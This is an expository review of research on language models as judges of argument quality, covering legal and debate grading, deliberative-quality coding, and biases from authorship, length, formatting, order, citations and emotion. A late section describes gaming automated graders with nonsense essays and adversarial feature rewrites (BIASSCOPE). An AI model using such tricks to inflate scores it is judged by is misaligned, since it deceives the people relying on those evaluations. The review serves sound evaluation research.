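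Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and other models then decided the cases as judges. Two law graduates separately read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the argument from each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge.

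The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, with a kappa of 0.12. Coin tosses would match at least that often about 8% of the time. Human labels this unreliable can't show whether a model's verdict on an individual pair is right, and Suttle and Lillis compared only how each writer did overall. Both graduates and the model judges picked GPT-5.1's arguments most often. The model judges also ranked GPT-4o last for persuasiveness, but neither graduate did.

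Suttle and Lillis infer that the model judges respond to something the graduates don't consider important. It could be a superficial feature, or a legal point the graduates missed. A further test suggests that substance plays some part. The researchers had the same model argue against itself, with one version given a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, although usually by a small margin (51% to 68% of decisions). But persuading a judge is a matter of effectiveness, and a model that predicts persuasion well might still judge sufficiency poorly.

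*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Such a proposal is partly an argument that a project is worth doing and that its method would work. A model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

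Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a confident researcher's scores were at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Like the unanimous Dagstuhl arguments, these are cases where experts have a clear view.

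The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none did clearly better than chance. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between most of them and the human estimate is too large to be noise. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work.

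The models seem to have failed partly because they gave weight to the question each proposal answered, such as how to anticipate attacks that no existing test covers. The researchers' rubric, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications still relied on it in 42% of cases. Removing the question improved accuracy on such pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them.

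The rubric did raise Fable 5's score, from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects. Models that saw these examples often justified their judgments by citing techniques a particular researcher seemed to like, which is a way to predict that researcher's preferences rather than assess the proposal.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time and better tools might well bring both closer to a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used its highest reasoning setting instead of its lowest, but none of the other models improved consistently at higher settings.

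### Survey participants as the reference

Pate and colleagues repeated four older experiments on political reasoning to compare ten models with members of the public. In two of these, participants had rated the strength of arguments for and against policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. The researchers subtracted the average rating of the arguments against from the average rating of those in favour, and checked whether this difference varied across the experimental conditions in the same way for models as for people.

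In the experiment on oil drilling and immigration, the correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.38 and 0.52 for six of the seven models that answered often enough. In the other experiment, on tax cuts and education, it was between −0.08 and 0.18 for all seven, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pate and colleagues conclude that models can't assess the strength of messages as people do.

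The models' near-zero correlation with participants' ratings in the second experiment may partly reflect good grading. The first experiment varied how strong the arguments were, so there was a real difference to detect. The second varied how polarised the parties were and how much the policy would affect the participant personally, neither of which makes an argument better. A good grader should ignore both, and its scores would then fail to track the participants' ratings. This is a conjecture, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

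Models that rated the arguments for a policy as stronger should also have supported the policy more. They usually did, but the correlation was weaker than for people (0.79 and 0.90). The models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Their support may have depended on other considerations, or their ratings of strength may have had little to do with how they weighed the arguments.

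### Why sufficiency may be harder than relevance

The older models had more trouble with sufficiency than with relevance. The experts also agreed less about sufficiency (alpha of 0.27) than about relevance (0.41). Several explanations are possible, but so far all are guesses.

One possible explanation is that a grader can judge relevance mostly from what an argument says, but judging sufficiency also depends on what is missing. In the letter about speed limits, a grader can see that the mayor's fraud has nothing to do with crashes. But to see why the next town's record is weak evidence, the grader has to know how rare pedestrian deaths are in small towns and notice which figures the letter leaves out. PaLM 2 improved when it explained its scores, which fits this explanation because a model can list what is missing as it writes. GPT-3.5 did not improve, which counts against it.

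Another possibility is that "enough" has no fixed threshold. A model may identify the same gaps as the experts but score them more leniently, which would produce negative alphas like GPT-3.5's. In that case, giving it a few scored examples should help a great deal, and much more than if the problem is missing knowledge.

A third possibility is that models confuse addressing the question with supporting an answer. The TASTE results suggest this, because models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question well. A letter that stays on the subject of speed limits might get a high score for sufficiency for the same reason. But research proposals are very different from letters, and nobody has tested this directly.

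Current models may have overcome some of these difficulties. In a 2024 position paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues argued that instruction-following models could assess arguments much more reliably because they can draw on knowledge from many contexts. The 90% that Dhole and colleagues reported for GPT-5.5 on pairs of Dagstuhl arguments is encouraging, but it measures how well the model picks the better argument, not how well it scores relevance and sufficiency separately. The model may also have seen the experts' scores in training. No study seems to have compared a leading 2026 model with experts on each of the taxonomy's qualities. A convincing one would need new arguments and several experts who each score all of them.

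An easier test uses edits with obvious effects instead of expert scores. Deleting the sentence about the mayor from the speed-limit letter should raise its relevance score and leave its sufficiency score unchanged. Deleting the sentence about crashes should lower the sufficiency score sharply, and adding reliable figures on how often cars hit people on those streets should raise it. If the two scores moved together after every edit, the grader would be giving a single general mark instead of judging relevance and sufficiency separately.

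## Grading whole speeches and public discussions

The tests described so far mostly gave a model one short argument, but people also argue in speeches and comment threads. Suppose a reader replies to the letter about speed limits, "Nobody died there the year before, either." This is a good objection to the letter's claim about the next town, since it suggests that the lower limit made no difference, but read alone it is only a fact. To score it, a grader has to read the thread and work out which of the letter's claims the reply is about.

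A speech contains many arguments but usually gets one score. If a speaker makes one strong argument and four weak ones, averaging them gives a low score, and counting only the best gives a high one. Unless the rubric says which method to use, the grader has to choose. Some qualities of a discussion, such as whether anyone answered an objection, can be judged only from the whole thread. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that models do worse at this level, especially at measuring how diverse or informative a discussion is.

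### Debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each, covering 76 topics. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, its computer system for debating people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and six automated methods produced the rest. Some of those methods joined arguments written by people, while another generated the whole text with GPT-2, an early language model. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models got much the same instructions. The question covers logic, structure and tone together, so the scores are closer to overall quality than to cogency.

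The researchers first compared the models with individual raters. They found pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and recalculated agreement using a weighted kappa. Several models agreed with the remaining rater about as well as the replaced person had, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely than the replaced person had.

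Predicting one person's scores better than a typical rater does is less impressive than it sounds. Those scores are so noisy that a model can do this and still be well short of perfect.

The second test compared each model's scores with the fifteen raters' average scores, using a rank correlation (Kendall's tau). Larger models generally did better, with a clear jump at about 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3, however, did poorly for such an advanced model. Asking for reasons before the score slightly improved the results of most of the larger models and worsened those of some small ones.

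### The same order with different scores

Which model did better sometimes depended on the test. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version but a lower rank correlation.

| | Scores for six speeches | Rank correlation with people | Weighted kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | – | – |
| Harsh judge | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
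| Erratic judge | 4, 3, 3, 5, 4, 5 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Weighted kappa compares the average gap between two sets of scores with the gap expected if each judge had assigned the same scores to speeches at random. The harsh judge always scores 2 points below people. Shuffling its scores among the speeches would also leave an average gap of 2, so kappa is 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though it ranks the speeches in the same order as people do. The erratic judge gets some of the order wrong but uses the same range of scores as people. Its average gap is 0.67, compared with 0.89 after shuffling, so kappa is 1 − 0.67/0.89, or 0.25.

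The stronger models in the study ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, though not by the same amount for every source. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive, and that averaging fifteen people's scores smooths out extremes. The second explanation can't account for the two-point gap, because averaging raters narrows the spread of scores without moving their mean.

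The mixture of sources probably made the ranking easier, because a judge can get much of the order right just by distinguishing expert debaters' speeches from GPT-2's. Comments under a newspaper article are likely to be more alike in quality, so a model that did well on these speeches might rank the comments less accurately.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two per topic. The best judge from each of five model families rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would agree. The judges' record on the original speeches is weak evidence that they would, because the automated speeches in that set all predate modern language models. The judges may generally prefer text written by models. The debaters could also have been at a disadvantage because their speeches were transcripts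 of people talking, while GPT-4.1's were written prose.

### Following a debate turn by turn

Judging a full debate, unlike judging an opening speech, requires keeping track of which arguments the other side has answered. In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe a system that does this by having a model read the speeches in order and write notes on each, using its notes on the earlier ones. Separate passes cover argument, use of sources, language and, in some debates, how well the speakers answer each other. A final step combines all the notes into a verdict.

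Liang and colleagues ran the system on GPT-3.5 and tested it on 22 debates from international student championships, each with eight speeches by four teams. It named a winning team 52% of the time. The stronger GPT-4, given the whole transcript at once, did so 35% of the time.

Neither figure is impressive. Choosing a team at random would be right 43% of the time, because in 16 of the 22 debates two teams went through to the next round and either counted as correct. With so few debates, the gap between 43% and 52% could easily be luck.

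GPT-4 did worse than chance because it favoured whoever spoke last. Over three rounds of judging, it chose the last team 56 times out of 66 and never chose either of the two teams that opened the debate. Liang and colleagues conjecture that the last speaker seems more convincing because they can rebut everyone else and nobody can reply. The newest comment in a thread always has this advantage, so a grader with GPT-4's bias might score a comment highly at first and lower once other people had posted below it.

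Better evidence for reading in order comes from 100 shorter online debates between two people, where users had voted separately on whose arguments were stronger. The researchers measured error on a scale from 0 (always matching the vote) to 1 (always naming the wrong side). A GPT-3.5 version that judged each quality separately but read the whole debate at once had an error of 0.52. Switching to GPT-4 lowered this only to 0.51, while reading the debate speech by speech lowered it to 0.48.

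The system's notes were originally useful partly because GPT-3.5 could take in only about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and a championship debate averaged about 15,000. Without the notes, the model often failed to finish. Current models can read far more, so that reason no longer applies, but the notes still give each debater a comment on each speech that the debater can check and dispute.

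### Coding the quality of public discussion

Deliberative quality is how well a discussion meets norms such as giving reasons and respecting others. Political scientists usually measure it by having trained people code each speech, often with the Discourse Quality Index. Hand-coding is slow, so most studies cover a few thousand speeches at most.

One way to automate the grading is to train a separate classifier for each norm. *AQuA* (2024) does this for 20 indicators and combines them into one score per comment. Another is to give a general-purpose model the written rubric, as Bosley (2025) did with the Discourse Quality Index. In *Can We Use Automated Approaches to Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025) compared more than 50 automated measures with human codes for 3,862 comments on news videos and found that performance varied strongly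 between types of method.

Frey, Puschmann and colleagues compared several open models before scoring 64,223 German comments about climate change, and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements. They conclude that models can reliably detect even storytelling and emotion, which are hard to classify because they are often implicit and some categories are rare.

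Overall accuracy can be misleading for a rare category. If 3% of comments tell a story, a program that never detects one is 97% accurate. Anyone using such scores needs to know, for each category, what share of the real cases the model finds and what share of its detections are correct.

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives unusually full figures for comparing models with trained coders. Liu and a second trained coder separately scored 200 short UK House of Commons speeches about public safety on three parts of the Discourse Quality Index. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each speech five times, and Liu combined the results by taking medians.

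The table shows agreement as Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure designed to stay stable when most items get the same score. Weighted kappa is in brackets.

| | Two coders | Models and lead coder (Liu) | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.57) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.93 (0.40) |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |

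On all three, the models agreed with Liu about as well as the second coder did. Liu concludes that the models could replace a human coder for justification and respect, but that people should still check the scores for counterarguments.

The 0.89 for respect is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it appears, because Liu marked 178 of the 200 speeches as neutral toward the groups they mentioned. A coder who marked every speech as neutral without reading it would get an AC1 of about 0.94 against Liu's scores, which is as high as the second coder's and higher than the models'.

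Liu prefers AC1 because kappa can fall close to zero when one score dominates, even if raters agree on most items. That is a fair reason to prefer AC1 for scores on respect, but a dominant score probably doesn't explain the two coders' kappa of 0.12 on justification, because the models and the second coder reached 0.57 on the same speeches.

The rarer scores show the problem more directly.

| Number of speeches out of 200 | Lead coder | Second coder | Models |
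|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated justification | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| Insults or stereotypes a group | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Affirms a group's dignity or contribution | 16 | 12 | 31 |
| Engages with an opponent's reasons | 95 | 2 | 27 |

The second coder found no speeches that insulted a group, so the two coders never agreed on an example. Without one, we can't measure how accurately a model detects such insults.

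The disagreement over counterarguments came from the rubric. Liu gave the top score to any speaker who engaged with an opposing view, even by reframing it, while the second coder required an explicit rebuttal. The models' scores fell between the two coders' scores but closer to the second coder's. In about a third of the speeches, the models and Liu gave scores at opposite ends of the scale. Liu argues that clearer rubric wording and worked examples would help more than a better model.

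Models also disagree with each other about justification. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models score 100 committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. On the index's original categories, the models' alpha averaged 0.40, but it was only 0.08 for level of justification. The models agreed much more about manners. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew up one rubric from academic papers and another from transcripts of ten other Knesset committee meetings. Alpha was 0.79 for respect and civility in the first and 0.83 for procedural decorum in the second.

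Rubrics based on transcripts had the highest agreement overall, with alphas of 0.57 to 0.58. Shizgal and colleagues see this as an advantage of these rubrics. But the rubrics left out justification and added categories such as the efficiency of the chair. Some of the gain may therefore come from omitting justification, which is the hardest category to score and the closest to argument quality.

### Averages and individual posts

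Researchers mostly use these scores to compare groups, where random errors tend to cancel out. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), for example, proposes that platform designers use scores to compare moderation methods.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used model scores as the main outcome of an experiment at Google DeepMind. They put 1,173 people into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy. Before the discussion, members of some groups talked to a chatbot that asked them to reflect on their views, members of other groups reflected alone, and members of others watched an unrelated video. A model then scored each message on an adapted Discourse Quality Index. The chatbot groups averaged 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups. If scores follow a bell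 curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group only about 59% of the time. The experiment can therefore detect the effect, but we can't infer much about any one group from it.

Grading errors that differ between the groups don't cancel. In this experiment the chatbot and the grader were the same model, Google's Gemma 4. If people picked up phrases from the chatbot that the grader scores highly, their scores would rise even if their discussions were no better. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a second Google model and had people check 108 messages, but both checks could miss a small bias toward one condition.

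Sets of discussions with similar average scores can also differ widely in how much their scores vary. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), discussions between language models averaged 2.94 on AQuA's scale, compared with 2.98 for Europolis, a deliberation among European citizens. But the models' scores varied less than a third as much as the human ones.

In the Knesset study, Shizgal and colleagues had another model, GPT-6-luna, judge whether three-turn exchanges were good or bad deliberation. It matched experts on 82% of 50 test exchanges, and the researchers then applied it to 36,341 exchanges. Its accuracy on the full set is probably lower, because the test left out exchanges on which the experts had disagreed. Even at 82%, about 6,500 of the verdicts would be wrong.

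Suppose a newspaper gets 10,000 comments a month, 1,000 of them badly argued, and hides those a grader marks as bad. The grader correctly labels 82% of the bad comments and 82% of the sound ones.

| | Hidden | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly argued | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 1,620 | 7,380 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,440 | 7,560 | 10,000 |

A researcher who only wants to know how common bad arguments are can correct for these errors. The grader marks 24.4% of comments as bad. If the researcher knows both error rates, the true share is

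(0.244 − 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.10

which is exactly right. The same calculation would also pick up a rise to 15% the following month.

Such a correction cannot help the people whose comments are hidden. Of the 2,440 hidden comments, 1,620 are sound, so about two in three were hidden by mistake. To reduce that share to one in twenty while still catching 82% of the bad comments, the grader would have to hide fewer than one in 200 sound comments, instead of 36 in 200. Liu's thesis likewise describes the House of Commons scores as "not a verdict on any individual speaker".

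Someone who posts 50 sound comments a year would lose about nine of them if the mistakes were random. If the mistakes depend on how a person writes, some people will lose far more and others hardly any.

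## How authorship, length and style change a model's score

Researchers test whether a grader's mistakes depend on who wrote a text, or how it was written, by keeping the argument the same, changing one other feature and comparing the scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls it a judgement bias when the score changes but the quality being graded does not. The testing tool described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also makes changes that should affect the score. This second check is necessary because a grader that gave every text the same score would pass any test for bias.

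A researcher can change the name on the speed-limit letter, or show it after a rival letter instead of before it, without changing its text. Length and tone are harder to test because someone has to rewrite the letter, and a longer version may also contain a better argument.

A grader's scores vary between runs, so if adding a woman's name to the letters changes no more scores than running the grader again does, the name has probably had no effect. The average score can hide a bias, because it stays the same if a name raises the scores of 15 letters out of 100 by one point and lowers the scores of another 15 by one point.

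### The same statement with a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether naming an author changes the ratings models give a text. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral) for the right position on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a label such as "a person", "a person from China", an unnamed language model or one of the four models, which produced 192,000 ratings.

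The models rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 1. With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater, and usually around 95%. All four models agreed less when told that the author came from China. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6 percentage points.

The drop was much larger on international politics, at 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2, 5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 3 for o3-mini. There was no visible drop on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more with "Chinese" authors.

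DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement arguing that Taiwan is a sovereign state when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave 95% to an argument for universal public healthcare attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that models treat people as sharing their government's position, and then score the statement from that position.

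This fits the pattern across topics better than a general hostility to Chinese people would. But a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its score. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels showing who wrote an answer and when it was written shifted models' verdicts, but the models often didn't mention the labels in their explanations.

Agreement with a statement is related to argument quality, but a reader can find the speed-limit letter well argued and still oppose the lower limit. DeepSeek might therefore have given both versions of the Taiwan statement the same score for sufficiency. But people's ratings of arguments depend heavily on whether they accept the conclusion, and if models' ratings do too, a drop in agreement would also lower their quality scores. Repeating the experiment with a rubric for cogency would show whether quality scores fall with agreement. It would need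 new models, because the four tested date from late 2024 and early 2025, and new texts, because those models were rating opinions that they or similar models had written.

An author's identity is sometimes relevant. The 2017 taxonomy treats credibility as part of effectiveness, and a traffic engineer's claim about crashes deserves more trust than a stranger's. But it's hard to see how nationality could be relevant to whether a statement's premises support its conclusion.

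The best-known test of gender cues used real arguments but changed too much at once. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, three models scored 2,184 arguments by company representatives, then scored them again after being told that the speaker was a woman or a man. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's strength scores moved up or down by an average of 0.22 points for women and 0.19 for men. Gemma 2's persuasiveness scores moved by 0.09 for women and 0.19 for men, mostly upwards for men.

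The second prompt also contained a prejudiced sentence about the speaker's gender. The changes may therefore come from that sentence, a bias in the model or ordinary variation between runs.

### Length, formatting and order

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content by padding answers to general questions from about 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Five models from 2024 and 2025 then chose the better version or called a tie. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five also compared complete answers with versions cut to 40% of their length, and were correct 88% to 100% of the time. They can evidently detect when length adds content, but the Llama and Gemini models also reward padding.

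*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares models with human raters in several languages. When people rated two answers equally good but the model chose one, it chose the longer one 69% of the time.

Both results come from general answers rather than arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models with simple instructions ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones. This doesn't show whether length raises or lowers an argument's score. A model's preference for length would be easy to miss on the Dagstuhl arguments, because length also predicts the experts' scores for them.

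Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five models strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, by 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o was closer to neutral at 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample was small, and one of the two people was the paper's author. The bias would matter more for long replies to a consultation than for letters that arrive as plain text.

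Results on whether models favour the answer shown first seem to conflict. When Soumik showed models the same answer twice, they hardly ever favoured the first copy. In *PRIMEAPE*, where the answers differed, models judging overall quality chose whichever answer came first in 16% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5%. The results probably differ because models can easily recognise identical texts as a tie, while order can affect their choice between different texts of similar quality.

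Order also affects verdicts on real arguments. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) found this problem when models were asked which of two messages had persuaded someone. A follow-up randomised the order and repeated each comparison with several paraphrases, but accuracy was still only 50% to 54%. Randomising can stop the order from favouring one side, but it doesn't make a model good at judging arguments.

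### Citations and emotion

Invented citations can mislead even strong models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired plain correct answers to factual questions with wrong answers that cited made-up studies and institutions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71% and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51%.

The questions probably did not cause the errors. In another test with questions from the same source, the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant, and the three models were right 99%, 92% and 93% of the time. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises tests that insert such cues artificially as unrealistic. This is a fair reason not to treat 79% as an estimate of everyday accuracy, but it does not undermine the finding that citations can mislead.

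*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on factual claims and found that citations, real or fabricated, raised the rate of false output. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised that rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the publication and the demographics of the cited authors made almost no difference, so a national label may hardly matter in a citation, even though it matters a great deal for opinions on Taiwan.

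Citations are hard to grade because a real one is a good reason to accept a premise, but a grader that can't look it up can't tell whether it is real. If the speed-limit letter cited a study of crashes, such a grader could make a mistake either by giving credit for the citation or by ignoring it.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) provides the best evidence on emotional tone. It uses 250 pairs of real arguments, in English and German, from parliaments, online debates and other sources. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the arguments to add or remove emotion while keeping the content. People and 11 models judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, both before and after the change.

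When arguments were rewritten to change their emotion, people's verdicts stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, and the models' verdicts stayed the same in roughly 48% to 68%. When verdicts changed, more emotion usually improved them, although for one set of German arguments it made people's verdicts worse twice as often as it made them better. Some of the changes may be due to the new wording, because the experiment had no rewrites that kept the emotion the same.

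The models resembled people only on average, and were barely better than chance at predicting whether emotion would help or hurt a particular argument. When the sample answer in the prompt mentioned a logical fallacy, two models that had otherwise rewarded emotion penalised it more often than they rewarded it. A newspaper could therefore unintentionally bias its grader against the mother's letter about her son by including such an example in the prompt.

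### Text written by models

Some model graders appear to favour text that models wrote, as when they rated GPT-4.1's debate speeches above those of expert debaters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a human committee and several language models marked an AI system's answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models all gave higher marks than the committee. They roughly agreed with it about style but missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses it had found. Models that were lenient towards all writing would produce the same result, so this is only weak evidence that they prefer text written by models.

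When Germani and Spitale asked models to rate statements without naming an author, any preference for a model's own text appeared small and inconsistent. Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models' statements. Grok 2 agreed with its own statements on healthcare systems 90% of the time and with the other models' statements 94% to 95% of the time. Telling a model that a language model had written a statement lowered agreement by less than one point for three of the four models and slightly raised it for o3-mini. If graders do favour text written by language models, they are probably responding to how it reads and not to a label.

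### Bad reasoning with a correct conclusion

Suppose a writer argues that lower speed limits save lives because slow cars weigh less. The conclusion is right but the reason is absurd. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses the term "fallacy oversight" for cases where a grader gives an argument like this a high score because it accepts the conclusion.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classifies a grader's failure to spot a bad inference as an error of knowledge or reasoning rather than a bias. Hiding the author's name from the grader or swapping the order in which it reads two letters won't help with this kind of error. A more capable model might help, as might a rubric with a question about each step of the argument.

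*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives two reasons why answers that come with reasoning are hard to grade. Developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without directly checking the steps. Judging the steps also takes more ability than judging the answer, because the grader has to verify each step.

The problem may be worse for public arguments, which often have no agreed answer. A grader with this weakness would base the score on its own estimate of how plausible the conclusion is, so its political lean could affect the score. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with everyday arguments.

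### Writers who aim at the score

Schools and testing companies used computers to mark essays long before chatbots existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that wrote fluent but nonsensical essays from up to three keywords. One commercial scoring system gave the program's essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6. Such systems relied on features that usually go with good writing, including length and unusual vocabulary, and could do little to check whether an essay made sense.

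A current language model would presumably recognise the nonsense, but any feature a grader rewards can stop being a useful sign of quality once writers know about it. Suppose half the letters to a newspaper are well argued, and 80% of those cite a source, compared with 20% of the rest. A letter with a citation is then well argued four times out of five. If the weaker writers learn that citations raise scores and 80% of them cite a source too, letters with a citation are no more likely to be well argued than letters without one.

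Computers can now search for such features automatically. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) had one model rewrite wrong answers to add a feature, such as apparent novelty, while keeping them wrong. If a second model made more mistakes judging the new versions, the researchers kept the feature and searched for more. Across seven fairly small judge models, error rates rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

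Lai and colleagues then used the method to build a harder benchmark, on which four of five leading models did no better than guessing. Because the benchmark was designed to be difficult, this result doesn't show how often ordinary writing would mislead the models. The search also kept any feature that raised the error rate at all, so some of the features it found probably did so by chance. It generally found fewer features in more capable models. Suttle and Lillis likewise found larger models much harder to persuade than small ones in one of their tests on legal cases.

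Many people will ask a chatbot to improve a letter, and the results may start to look alike. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares what people and models argue on the same questions. On whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on tables, three of six people and all five models argued that diners should be able to season their own food. In other examples, people made more specific points than the models, such as that we should eat less meat because industrial products have become worse and less safe. *CLEAR* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's positive tone could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it.

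If a grader prefers chatbots' style, people who write their own letters will lose marks, which will give more of them a reason to use a chatbot. The scores would also become less useful as letters grew more alike, because small differences in wording would decide more of the rankings.

### How well the remedies work

Hiding the author's name is the simplest remedy. It completely removes the effect of labels, so it would have prevented DeepSeek's 24-point drop. It helps less when the content of a letter reveals who wrote it, as the mother's does, and it also hides the author's relevant expertise.

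A University of Zurich press release on the German science news service idw suggests scoring a text with and without its source and treating any difference between the scores as a warning. In a statement from the university, Spitale goes further and calls language models "useful assistants, but never judges".

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the model twice with the texts swapped and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that this raised agreement with people by 1 to 5 percentage points on ordinary chatbot answers, but lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points on a test where one answer was clearly better. Much of the difference arose because people had called 24% of the ordinary pairs ties, so extra ties often matched their verdicts, while the other test counted every tie as a mistake. An editor can reasonably treat conflicting verdicts as "too close to call". Telling a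 model that the order is random did not help in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025), which tested ratings of similarity.

Yin and colleagues tried two other remedies. One warns the model about a particular bias before it judges, and the other asks it to check its first verdict for that bias and decide again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices or, for order bias, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped.

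| Bias and model | No remedy | Warning | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations: Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Citations: gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Citations: Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Length: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length: gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length: Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Order: Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
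| Order: gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Order: Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

Warnings worked best against invented citations, while self-checks were most effective against length. But the citations always appeared in the wrong answer, so a model could have done very well by distrusting every citation. The test therefore can't show whether the warning made models better at spotting false authority or just more suspicious of all sources. That suspicion would be unfair to a writer who cited a real study.

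Asking a model to reason before it answers also has mixed effects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning made verdicts more consistent for every bias tested. In Soumik's experiments, reasoning reduced Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49, but four of the five models became more favourable to padding, and GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26.

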